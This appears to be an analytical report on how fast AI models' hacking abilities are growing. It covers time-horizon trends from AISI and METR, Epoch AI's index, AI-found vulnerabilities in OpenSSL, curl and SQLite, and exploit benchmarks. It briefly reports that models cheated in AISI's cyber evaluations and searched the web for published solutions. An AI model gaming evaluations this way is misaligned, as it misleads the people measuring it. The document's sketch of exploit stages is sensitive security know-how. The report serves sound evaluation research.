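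Solving all six of AISI's long tasks also doesn't establish that Mythos Preview has an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take an expert a working day. Suppose that a model either always solves a given long task or never does, as METR found for about two-thirds of GPT-5's tasks near its horizon. If Mythos Preview could solve 80% of all such hacking tasks, it would have a 26% chance of solving every one in a random sample of six. Even if it could solve only 61%, it would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The result does show that Mythos Preview could do many tasks of that length.

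Results on short tasks also affect the fitted curve, sometimes in unexpected ways. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which lengthened the 50% horizon and shortened the 80% one. A model can therefore solve nearly every long task in a set and still have a modest 80% horizon if it occasionally fails short ones.

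AISI's later figures suggest this happened in its own tests. Around the start of July 2026, AISI put the 80% horizon of the leading models at roughly two hours, with the usual 2.5 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* lists GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 among the models in that experiment, but not Mythos Preview.

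Two hours is about eight times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, or roughly three doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that increase should have taken about 14 months, but AISI published the new figure nine months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. Allowing for some differences in how AISI fitted the two estimates, the leading models were at least five months ahead of a trend line drawn through Sonnet 4.5. That is a large departure from the trend, but much smaller than a 30-fold leap.

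### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI's method does not need human timings. It combines scores from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about building exploits, into a single index. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its index of general ability, where each test has its own logistic curve relating a model's ability to its expected score. In its general form, the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

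where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test and a is how steeply scores rise. Models that have taken several tests link those tests together. If the same models score 90% on one test and 20% on another, the second must be harder, and a newer model's score on the harder test can then place it on the same scale as an older model that took only the easy one.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the index from early 2025 onward. A model's lead over the trend, in months, is the number of points it scores above the line divided by the number of points the line rises per month. On a chart of time horizons, a model with twice the horizon predicted by the line is one doubling time ahead.

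By this measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Neither interval includes zero, so both models probably beat the trend. Seven months is also a lot compared with the period that set the trend, which was little more than a year, from early 2025 to April 2026.

The index also has weaknesses. It mixes tests that give a model one attempt with tests that count any success in eight, twelve or sixteen attempts. It provides little evidence about finding unknown flaws, because so few of its tests measure that. Epoch AI and AISI both found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 above trend, but these findings are not fully independent, because the index includes AISI's puzzles and network tests. It also includes two sets of results from Lyptus Research.

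### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Epoch AI distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview. The "early" version, from an internal Anthropic checkpoint, was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The "April" version, which went to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, was much stronger. In the spring of 2026, some people argued that Mythos Preview was barely better than GPT-5.5 and others called it a huge advance. Both groups could cite test results because there were two versions.

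Not everyone tested the same version. METR added the early version to its chart on 8 May. AISI tested two checkpoints, and the newer one became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, the second of AISI's simulated networks. Many of the tests used in early comparisons with GPT-5.5 were also nearly saturated, so even the April version's results could make the two models look alike.

The choice of version matters a great deal for a trend line, because a chart of release dates puts both versions in April 2026. Switching from the early version to the April version therefore moves the point straight up. If the early version was about level with GPT-5.5, it was roughly three months ahead of trend. The April version was seven months ahead, so the other four months would have come from further work on the same model inside Anthropic.

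### A single jump or faster growth

AISI also tested how much its February trend line depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time ranged only from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This is good evidence that no single release had created the trend up to then. The test can't detect errors that affect every model, such as incorrect task lengths, or show whether the trend continued. AISI left open whether the spring 2026 models were a one-off break or the start of faster growth.

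Refitting a trend line to include a new model is also a weak test for a jump, because one point has little effect on the slope of a line through many others, even when it lies well above them. When AISI added Mythos Preview to its calculation from METR's software results, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

Later models would stay about seven months ahead of the old line if there had been a one-off jump, but their lead would widen if growth had become faster. For example, if the doubling time had halved, each month would bring two months of progress at the old rate, and a model released six months after Mythos Preview would be about 13 months ahead of the old line. But Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview's lead already runs from 3 to 13 months. Two models from the same spring are too few to choose between the explanations, and doing so with any confidence would take at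 least another half-year of comparable results.

With so few points, the estimated trend can depend heavily on the chosen start date, as an analysis of general ability shows. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that growth on a general capability index sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster period begins with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it begins with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. The later start leaves only about two months of data before Mythos Preview, so nearly all of the estimated speed-up comes from that one model.

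The same release can also look abrupt or gradual depending on whether the success threshold is 50% or 80%. On METR's software tasks, according to Metavert's figures, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, about 2.4 times as long. The 80% horizon rose from 49 minutes to 70, about 1.4 times as long. The release looks like a leap in what the model can sometimes do, but ordinary progress in what it can do reliably.

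Still, a trend based on few data points can turn out to be real. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues saw signs that growth had been faster since 2024, but had low confidence in that trend because it covered only seven models. *Time Horizon 1.1* later gave a faster rate for the period, which *METR time horizons now 10x year* treats as confirmation. In February 2026 AISI also estimated a faster pace, and two models exceeded that pace soon afterward.

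### Where the measurements run out

More models would help only if the tests could still measure them. AISI's longest puzzle takes an expert 12 hours, and METR warns that its own measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Researchers need tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves to estimate its horizon from a logistic curve. When a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, they can't tell where its success would begin to fall, which is why AISI's error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend so far upward. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

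Human timings are also scarcest for the longest tasks. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and has only a few timings for the six longest. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. For the rest, both rely largely on estimates, and METR found that about 80% of its estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. A fourfold error equals two doublings, or more than nine months of progress at AISI's February rate. Errors on different tasks partly cancel out, but six tasks are too few for this to help much.

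The errors may also be biased in one direction. Tasks with the longest estimated lengths are disproportionately those whose lengths were overestimated, which would inflate the 50% horizons of the newest models most. METR estimates that correcting for this could cut those horizons by around 30%, but the estimate is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A 30% cut equals about two and a half months of growth at a 4.7-month doubling time. If AISI's tasks had a similar bias, correcting for it would shrink the lead of the spring 2026 models but not remove it. The effect on AISI's figures could differ, however, because they use 80% success, and METR expects errors in task lengths to make 80% horizons too short.

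Cheating may also inflate scores. Peters caught models searching the web for published solutions and then restricted their network access, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. But AISI's fixed token limit makes newer models look weaker than they are. In its July results, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so any doubling time holds only for a particular token limit.

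Estimates from after May 2026 have not settled whether growth became faster. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, two months after Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI judged it only modestly better. That would roughly fit a return to the old pace after a jump, but two months is a short time to see a difference. As of late November, the latest doubling time on AISI's blog was from July, and Metavert found in October that METR had not updated its page since 8 May. The published trend lines therefore stop before GPT-6 Astra. Its gains on Irregular's tasks and its success on Zero Energy suggest that rapid growth continued, but neither result can be converted into months ahead of trend.

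## Finding unknown flaws in real software

The testers knew the solutions to all the hacking tasks behind those trend lines. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software, so a model that finds more of them may have become more skilled or may just have searched more.

### From a suspicion to a confirmed flaw

A person or AI agent looking for flaws first chooses which code to read, since large projects can have millions of lines. While reading, the searcher may suspect a flaw, such as a program copying incoming data into a block of memory without checking that it fits. The searcher then tries to confirm the flaw, often by making the program crash, and judges how severe it is. A flaw that strangers can trigger over the internet is usually worse than one that only the computer's owner can trigger. Finally, the searcher reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, who check it,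 fix it and often publish it under a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

Fuzzing automated part of this work long before language models did. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and detects crashes. Each crash is good evidence of a bug. But a fuzzer only tests code that someone has connected it to, and it can miss flaws that appear only with an unusual combination of inputs.

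Language models readily flag code as flawed, but many of their warnings are false. This is a serious problem because sound code greatly outnumbers flawed code. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that flags nine of the ten, and also flags 5% of the sound functions, produces nine real warnings and about 500 false ones. If it flagged only 0.1% of the sound functions, it would produce the same nine real warnings and about ten false ones, and maintainers would have time to read its reports.

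Too many bad reports can shut down a source of good ones. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort blames bad reports for the end of the program that paid outsiders to report flaws in curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix flaws.

### First finds, 2024

A researcher made one early find with a simple tool. In a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2024), the researcher described using the French model Mistral-Medium almost six months earlier to find a memory flaw in the core of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

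In August 2024, DARPA, a US military research agency, held the semifinal of its AI Cyber Challenge. Nearly 40 automated systems searched five real projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA (2024), the systems together found 22 of these flaws and fixed 15. They also found one real bug, in the database engine SQLite. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* says human researchers might call the bug trivial.

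That bug prompted Google to test its own agent, Big Sleep, on SQLite. Google's security team Project Zero had built the agent with Google DeepMind. The team gave Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that nobody had fixed (Google Project Zero, 2024). They thought having a starting point suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search.

Big Sleep, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a memory flaw in SQLite that an attacker could probably have exploited. At first it had only a vague idea of what might be wrong. Its first test failed because a component was missing, so it rewrote the test to use a different one. The new test crashed the program, though the cause was not quite the problem the agent had been looking for. The agent explained the flaw clearly only after seeing the crash, so its success depended largely on being able to run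 the program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

The team then ran a standard fuzzer for 150 CPU-hours without finding the same flaw. This makes the find more impressive, but the fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries, and some of the existing fuzzing setups for SQLite did not cover the flawed code. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

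Google also used language models to improve fuzzing. Its OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source software, but someone has to write a small program, called a fuzz target, to connect the fuzzer to each part of a project. Google's *Leveling up fuzzing* (2024) reports that AI-written fuzz targets extended testing in 272 projects and led to the discovery of 26 new vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and had probably been there for two decades. The model wrote the tests and the fuzzer found the crashes, so the results are weak evidence of whether the model could have spotted the flaws by reading the code.

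OSS-Fuzz had helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years, roughly 1,400 a year, so the 26 found in a year and a half were a small addition. But those 26 were in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. By the end of 2024, language models could help find flaws that older methods had missed, though people usually narrowed the search and other software confirmed the result.

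### Hit rates and false alarms, 2025

The security researcher Sean Heelan made the best early measurement of how often a model finds a known flaw and how often it raises a false alarm. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand in the part of Linux that shares files over a network. The model received about 3,300 lines of code containing the flaw and was told what type of flaw to look for.

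In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times and raised a false alarm 28 times. (These published counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found it. The gap between 8 and 3 could be luck, but the gap between 8 and 0 almost certainly isn't. Models were improving at this task, though their success rate was still low.

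Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw once in 100 runs. But one of the other reports described a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about. Spotting it required working out what happens when two connections use the same session at once. Heelan estimated the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50.

Heelan called o3 a leap forward, mainly because its answers were now correct often enough to justify an expert's time. A threshold like this can make gradual progress feel sudden. If reading fifty bad reports to find one serious flaw is worth the effort but reading two hundred isn't, a modest improvement in the model can make it worth using.

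XBOW, a company whose agent tests websites from the outside, reduced false alarms by checking its agent's findings automatically. For one common type of flaw, which lets an attacker's code run in a visitor's browser, a separate program opened the page and checked whether the code had run. In 2025 the agent reached first place in the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that it also came first worldwide for the second quarter.

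Companies accepted 49% of the submissions they had ruled on, according to the figures in XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, although it also says that they confirmed every submission. Of nearly 1,060 submissions, companies had fixed 130 and accepted another 303 as valid, for a total of 433. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as merely informative and 36 as not applicable, which brings the number with a verdict to 886. They had yet to decide on 158. Duplicates are usually real flaws that someone else reported first, and counting them raises the share to 72%.

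Either share is far better than 1 in 50, although XBOW's staff also reviewed the findings before submission, as HackerOne's rules required. The top ranking is harder to interpret because XBOW's agent could scan thousands of web applications at once, and so outscore the best human researchers without matching their skill on any particular target.

### From 37% to 86% in DARPA's contest

The AI Cyber Challenge held its final in August 2025, a year after the semifinal. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, compared with 37% in the semifinal. They fixed 43 of the planted flaws and also found 18 real ones. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task.

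Better models probably explain only part of this increase. The teams had also spent another year on their systems, and the organisers had changed the rules and chosen new targets. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final, reports that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. It also notes that 30 of the 63 flaws were in recent code changes that the organisers had pointed out to the systems, which left much less code to search.

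Fuzzing also still contributed a lot to the results. One team, 42-b3yond-6ug, relied mainly on fuzzing and traditional program analysis, and used language models for supporting jobs such as producing inputs for the fuzzer. It earned 70.1 points for finding flaws and proving they were real, second only to Team Atlanta's 79.6. It may have ranked so high partly because other systems broke down. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap in final scores to whether each system kept running for the whole contest, about 143 hours.

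False alarms were less of a problem in the contest. To score for a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, and for most teams more than 80% of these submissions were valid. So only three months after Heelan's experiment, false alarms were manageable for flaws that software could confirm automatically, though they remained a problem for flaws that don't cause a crash or another clear signal.

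### AISLE's finds in OpenSSL

AISLE's results show that AI systems could find flaws in heavily checked software well before Mythos Preview came out. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE's system found three of the four vulnerabilities OpenSSL published in September 2025, all twelve in January 2026 and five of seven in April.

AISLE has a product to sell, but the maintainers' own records support its account of at least one January flaw. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE's researchers and a researcher from another company, Metadust, for that flaw. The published flaws don't show how much AISLE spent or how many of the possible flaws its system identified turned out not to be real.

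Counts based on publication dates can also make months of steady work look like a jump. OpenSSL published twelve flaws on one day in January, up from three in September. AISLE had found and reported the twelve over the autumn and winter, according to its own account, which Schneier quotes in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*.

### The surge of spring 2026

The number of flaws Anthropic reported finding with its models rose quickly in early 2026. It reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 in open-source software, and Mozilla credited Claude with several of the vulnerabilities it fixed in Firefox 148. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

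Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model. It also committed $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

The number of published flaws then rose sharply. Epoch AI counted the vulnerabilities rated high or critical at 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the figures to grow further because many flaws take time to appear in public records.

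Several organisations in the project also praised the model. Mozilla rated it as good as elite security researchers, though the model had found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but that claim also covered OpenAI's models.

This is strong evidence that organisations found many more serious flaws that spring, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them. As Epoch AI points out, Project Glasswing brought a surge in spending along with the new model, and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

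More searching alone could produce a rise of this size. Suppose that each scan of some code has an 8% chance of finding any given flaw, which was o3's success rate in Heelan's smaller test. After n independent scans, the expected share of flaws found is

1 − 0.92ⁿ

One scan finds 8% of the flaws, and five scans find about 34%, or 4.3 times as many. That is a bigger increase than the one recorded in May, and it requires no improvement in the model. The counts therefore can't rule out spending as the cause of the surge. But this comparison doesn't show that spending caused it, because real flaws vary in difficulty and someone would have to sort through the extra false alarms.

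The count also lacks a comparison group of similar organisations without access to Mythos Preview, which would give some idea of how much of the rise came from the general spread of AI tools. Flaws can take weeks or months to be published, so people may have used earlier models to find some of those recorded in April.

### One flaw in curl

curl is useful as a test because other AI tools had already searched it. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, says in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that those tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Someone with access to Mythos Preview then used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg the report.

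The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, which was of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not security flaws, and hardly any of these were false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model was significantly better than earlier tools at finding flaws, and called the publicity "primarily marketing".

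According to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), many people replied that curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world. This objection has some force, because if earlier tools had already found almost every flaw, even a far better model would have had little left to find. Epoch AI takes the result as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good, and suggests they had found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

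But curl probably still had undiscovered flaws. While Stenberg was drafting the post, researchers, many of whom use AI, were still sending him reports of suspected flaws. If even a few of those were real, the Mythos Preview scan had missed flaws that others could find. Still, this was one scan of one project, and Stenberg accepted that the model might do much better elsewhere.

Stenberg wrote that any project that had not yet used AI tools would probably find a huge number of flaws by using them. This suggests another explanation for the surge at the 21 organisations. Mythos Preview may have been the first AI tool to search much of their code thoroughly, whereas several others had already searched curl's.

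### Recognising a flaw in supplied code

AISLE made the most widely cited case that Mythos Preview's finds were less special than they seemed. Fort's team gave eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning.

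The models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview. They were given the flawed function, an explanation of where its data came from, and sometimes a hint about what to consider. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects to the test for this reason, and Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully independent search. Fort replies that a good scaffold would select promising code and pass it to the model in much the same way. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether a scaffold could pick out the right function from an entire operating system.

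After a reader reported that one of the models still flagged the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort's team ran a follow-up test of six models, three times on each version of the code. The models recognised the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Three of them reported a flaw every time on both versions, so their warnings could not be used to tell which version was safe. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was right every time.

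*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026), a controlled experiment, made the task somewhat more realistic by supplying whole files. It tested three models other than Mythos Preview on six flaws with good public evidence linking them to Mythos Preview. For each flaw, the models received the file or files containing it, between about 500 and 4,500 lines of code, without being told what was wrong. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with tools for reading the code and a limit of 15 minutes on each stage. To succeed, it had to identify the exact flaw, how an attacker could trigger it and what harm could follow.

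The models succeeded in only 6 of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 had five of the successes, finding the FreeBSD flaw three times and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg twice. A model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 found the FreeBSD flaw once, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found none of the flaws. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. In most failed attempts, the model soon settled on a different suspicious piece of code in the same file.

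Only the GPT-5.5 results are clearly from a spring 2026 model. The model identifier given for "Claude Opus 4.7" appears to belong to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and the version of Kimi K2 also seems to date from 2025. Some of the rejected reports may have described real flaws other than the intended ones. The experiment included no files known to be free of flaws, so it could not measure how often the models raised false alarms.

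Even so, the two experiments show how much supplying the right code matters. Kimi K2 recognised the flaw in all three runs when Fort's team gave it the flawed FreeBSD function, but missed it in all three when David and Gervais gave it the surrounding files, nearly 3,000 lines in total. The prompts differed, and perhaps the model version did too, but Heelan saw the same pattern with o3, whose success rate fell from 8% to 1% as the amount of code grew.

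Neither experiment included Mythos Preview, so they can't show how much better it was than other models under the same conditions. Anthropic's search also involved many more attempts. A model with a 2% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt has about a 6% chance of finding it in three attempts and about a 98% chance in 200. GPT-5.5 might therefore have found more of the six flaws in a search as large as Anthropic's. David and Gervais conclude that the public evidence does not yet separate the effect of the model's ability from the effects of the scaffold and the size of the search.

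### The PHP flaws

By the autumn of 2026, researchers were using other companies' models to find serious flaws in widely used software. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that researchers had found them during audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites.

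This makes it unlikely that the ability to help find such flaws was exclusive to one model for long. It is weaker evidence about whether skill jumped, because the reports that established the basic facts do not show how many false leads the researchers followed, how much they spent, or whether an older model could have found the same flaws with the same guidance.

### Skill, precision, price and scale

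Models' skill at finding unknown flaws seems to have grown fairly gradually up to early 2026. In 2024 they needed a hint or a fuzzer. By mid-2025 they occasionally found flaws on their own, and by that autumn AISLE's system was regularly finding them in OpenSSL. Mythos Preview may have been a large step beyond this, but nobody has published a test of it and its predecessors on the same unfamiliar code with the same budget.

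There is better evidence that precision improved. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare, another company in Project Glasswing, also noticed few false alarms, and attributes this partly to the model's skill at building exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real. Some false alarms remained, including three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. But even a moderate improvement in precision saves maintainers a lot of work and can make it practical to search much more code.

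Fort describes Mythos Preview, the best model that April, as costing several times as much as Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's credits covered much of the cost for members of Project Glasswing, so they could search far more than they might have paid for themselves. The clearest jump in spring 2026 was therefore in the scale of searching. That increase, together with better precision, could explain most of the surge in recorded flaws.

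The evidence that skill rose rapidly is somewhat stronger for the autumn. On Irregular's zero-day tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was at least double GPT-5.6 Sol's at every level below Elite. Those tasks also tested skills other than finding flaws in source code, but a doubling between two successive models is still fast, and an industry-wide surge in spending would not by itself explain it.

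## Turning a known flaw into a working exploit

A model's skill at exploiting flaws is easier to measure than its skill at finding them, because testers can give every model the same flaw and the same budget. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as success. Some testers accept a crash, while others accept only full control of the target, and the same models can get very different results under the two rules.

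### From a crash to control

Many serious flaws let an attacker make a program read or write memory it should not touch. Usually the program then crashes, which can take a server offline but does not let the attacker run their own code. To run code, the attacker has to write chosen values to a chosen place in memory while the program keeps running.

Software makers have added protections that make flaws harder to exploit. Address randomisation moves a program's code and data to new places in memory each time it starts, so an attacker who can write to memory does not know where to write. A sandbox isolates part of a program, so that taking over that part gives no access to the rest. An attacker has to get around each protection, sometimes by using a second flaw.

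Building an exploit therefore takes several steps, in order. In a web browser, the attacker first has to reach the flawed code and trigger the flaw, then gain controlled access to memory inside the sandbox, then gain access to memory outside it, and finally run their own code. An attacker who completes every step but the last still does not control the program.

### GPT-4 and the published flaws of 2024

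Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (April 2024) that GPT-4 had exploited 13 of 15 published flaws, or 87%. A "one-day" vulnerability is publicly known, but some users have not yet fixed it. The sample covered websites, Python packages and software for running containers, and just over half the flaws had a severity rating of high or critical. GPT-4 worked through a scaffold of 91 lines of code, with a terminal, a browser and web search. GPT-3.5, eight open models and two ordinary scanning tools exploited none of the flaws.

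The 87% figure counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded, and single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. When Fang and colleagues withheld the published description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15. It still identified the right flaw in a third of cases, so it failed to exploit some flaws even after finding them.

The rise from 0% with GPT-3.5 to 87% with GPT-4 looks like a jump, and Fang and colleagues suggested that it might be an "emergent capability", though they said this needed more investigation. Ten days later, Rohlf (2024) objected in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long and all linked from the official database entries. Since the agent could search the web, it might have looked them up. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions without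 web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the 15 flaws were published after GPT-4's training data ended, and that it exploited nine of those 11. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have recalled the exploits from training, but it could still have found them by searching the web. The drop to 7% without descriptions also fits Rohlf's account, because an agent that doesn't know which flaw it is looking for can't look up the exploit. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts on ethical grounds, and Rohlf complained that nobody could check what the agent had done without the prompts, code or outputs. On this evidence, GPT-4 could carry out a published attack, which GPT-3.5 could not, but it may not have been able to devise one.

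Fang and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply to Rohlf, whose *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* had also disputed the group's previous paper. Their next study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), moved away from published descriptions. It used teams of agents on 14 real flaws and reported results up to 4.3 times better than those of earlier agent designs. The ratio is large, but the starting point was probably low. Multiplying GPT-4's earlier 7% by 4.3 would give only about 30%.

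CVE-Bench, launched in 2025, was a harder test of the same kind, with 40 critical flaws in web applications. Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that an agent succeeds if it does any one of eight kinds of damage, such as logging in as an administrator or copying secret data. The launch tests used GPT-4o, and the best agent exploited about 13% of the flaws when given a description and 10% without one. The agents failed mostly because they did not explore the application enough.

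GPT-4o, a newer model than the one Fang and colleagues used, did far worse on a larger set of more serious flaws. The agents and rules also differed, but the result is another reason to think the 87% depended heavily on an easy sample.

OpenAI later tested its own models on CVE-Bench. According to Epoch AI, the company uses 34 of the 40 applications, gives the model neither a description nor the source code, and reports the average success rate of single attempts. Its scores therefore aren't directly comparable to the 13%.

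### CyberGym, where a crash is enough

The CyberGym benchmark contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model receives the unfixed code, which averages about 390,000 lines, and a description of the flaw. It must produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the fixed one. This tests only the early stages of turning a flaw into an exploit, but scores are available for models released more than a year apart.

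| Model | Released | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 67%, later revised to 74% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83% |

Yan reports the first two scores from the benchmark's launch, and the others are from Anthropic's own tests. The change of tester may account for some of the rise between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, which were also six months apart.

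Mythos Preview does not stand out on this test. It beat Opus 4.6 by 16 percentage points on the original figures, but by only 9 on the revised figure. That 9-point gain is smaller than Opus 4.6's gain over Opus 4.5. But Mythos Preview had little room to do better. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, and it suspects that the test is essentially saturated. The best models can crash more than 95% of the programs when any flaw counts, and they lose points mainly by triggering the wrong flaw.

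### Two exploits against 181

By contrast, Anthropic found a large difference between two of its models on the Firefox browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox 147 into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

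The test was easier than attacking a real browser. Anthropic ran Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites, without the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences. It gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found and ran five attempts from each group, 250 in all. If the 181 successes come from those 250 attempts, the success rate was 72%.

Almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws, because Mythos Preview consistently identified them as the most promising, whichever group of crashes it started from. It exploited four different flaws across the main test and a second version without those two, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The 90-fold gap therefore mostly reflects how much more reliably Mythos Preview exploited a few promising flaws. That reliability is still a large practical advance, since an attacker needs only one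 working exploit.

### ExploitGym, with the crash supplied

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers far more targets, with 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw, so the early steps are already done. It has two hours to run unauthorized code and retrieve a hidden flag, and it must use the intended flaw.

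Wang and colleagues first switched off the standard protections, then repeated the successful tasks with them on.

| Model | Exploits, protections off | Exploits, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Within Anthropic's series, the score rose tenfold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. In OpenAI's series, it rose less steeply, from 54 to 120. Opus 4.6's score is also a poor guide to what other models could do at the time, because GPT-5.4 scored more than three times as high. Mythos Preview scored about three times as high as GPT-5.4 with the protections off, and 15 times as high with them on, when success requires an extra step.

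Some of the low scores may reflect models stopping early or refusing tasks rather than a lack of ability. Opus 4.7 scored below its predecessor because it often stopped after concluding early that a flaw could not be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Opus 4.6, however, had reached its limit. In a separate experiment with six hours per task, it made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview reached 204 exploits, according to Yan.

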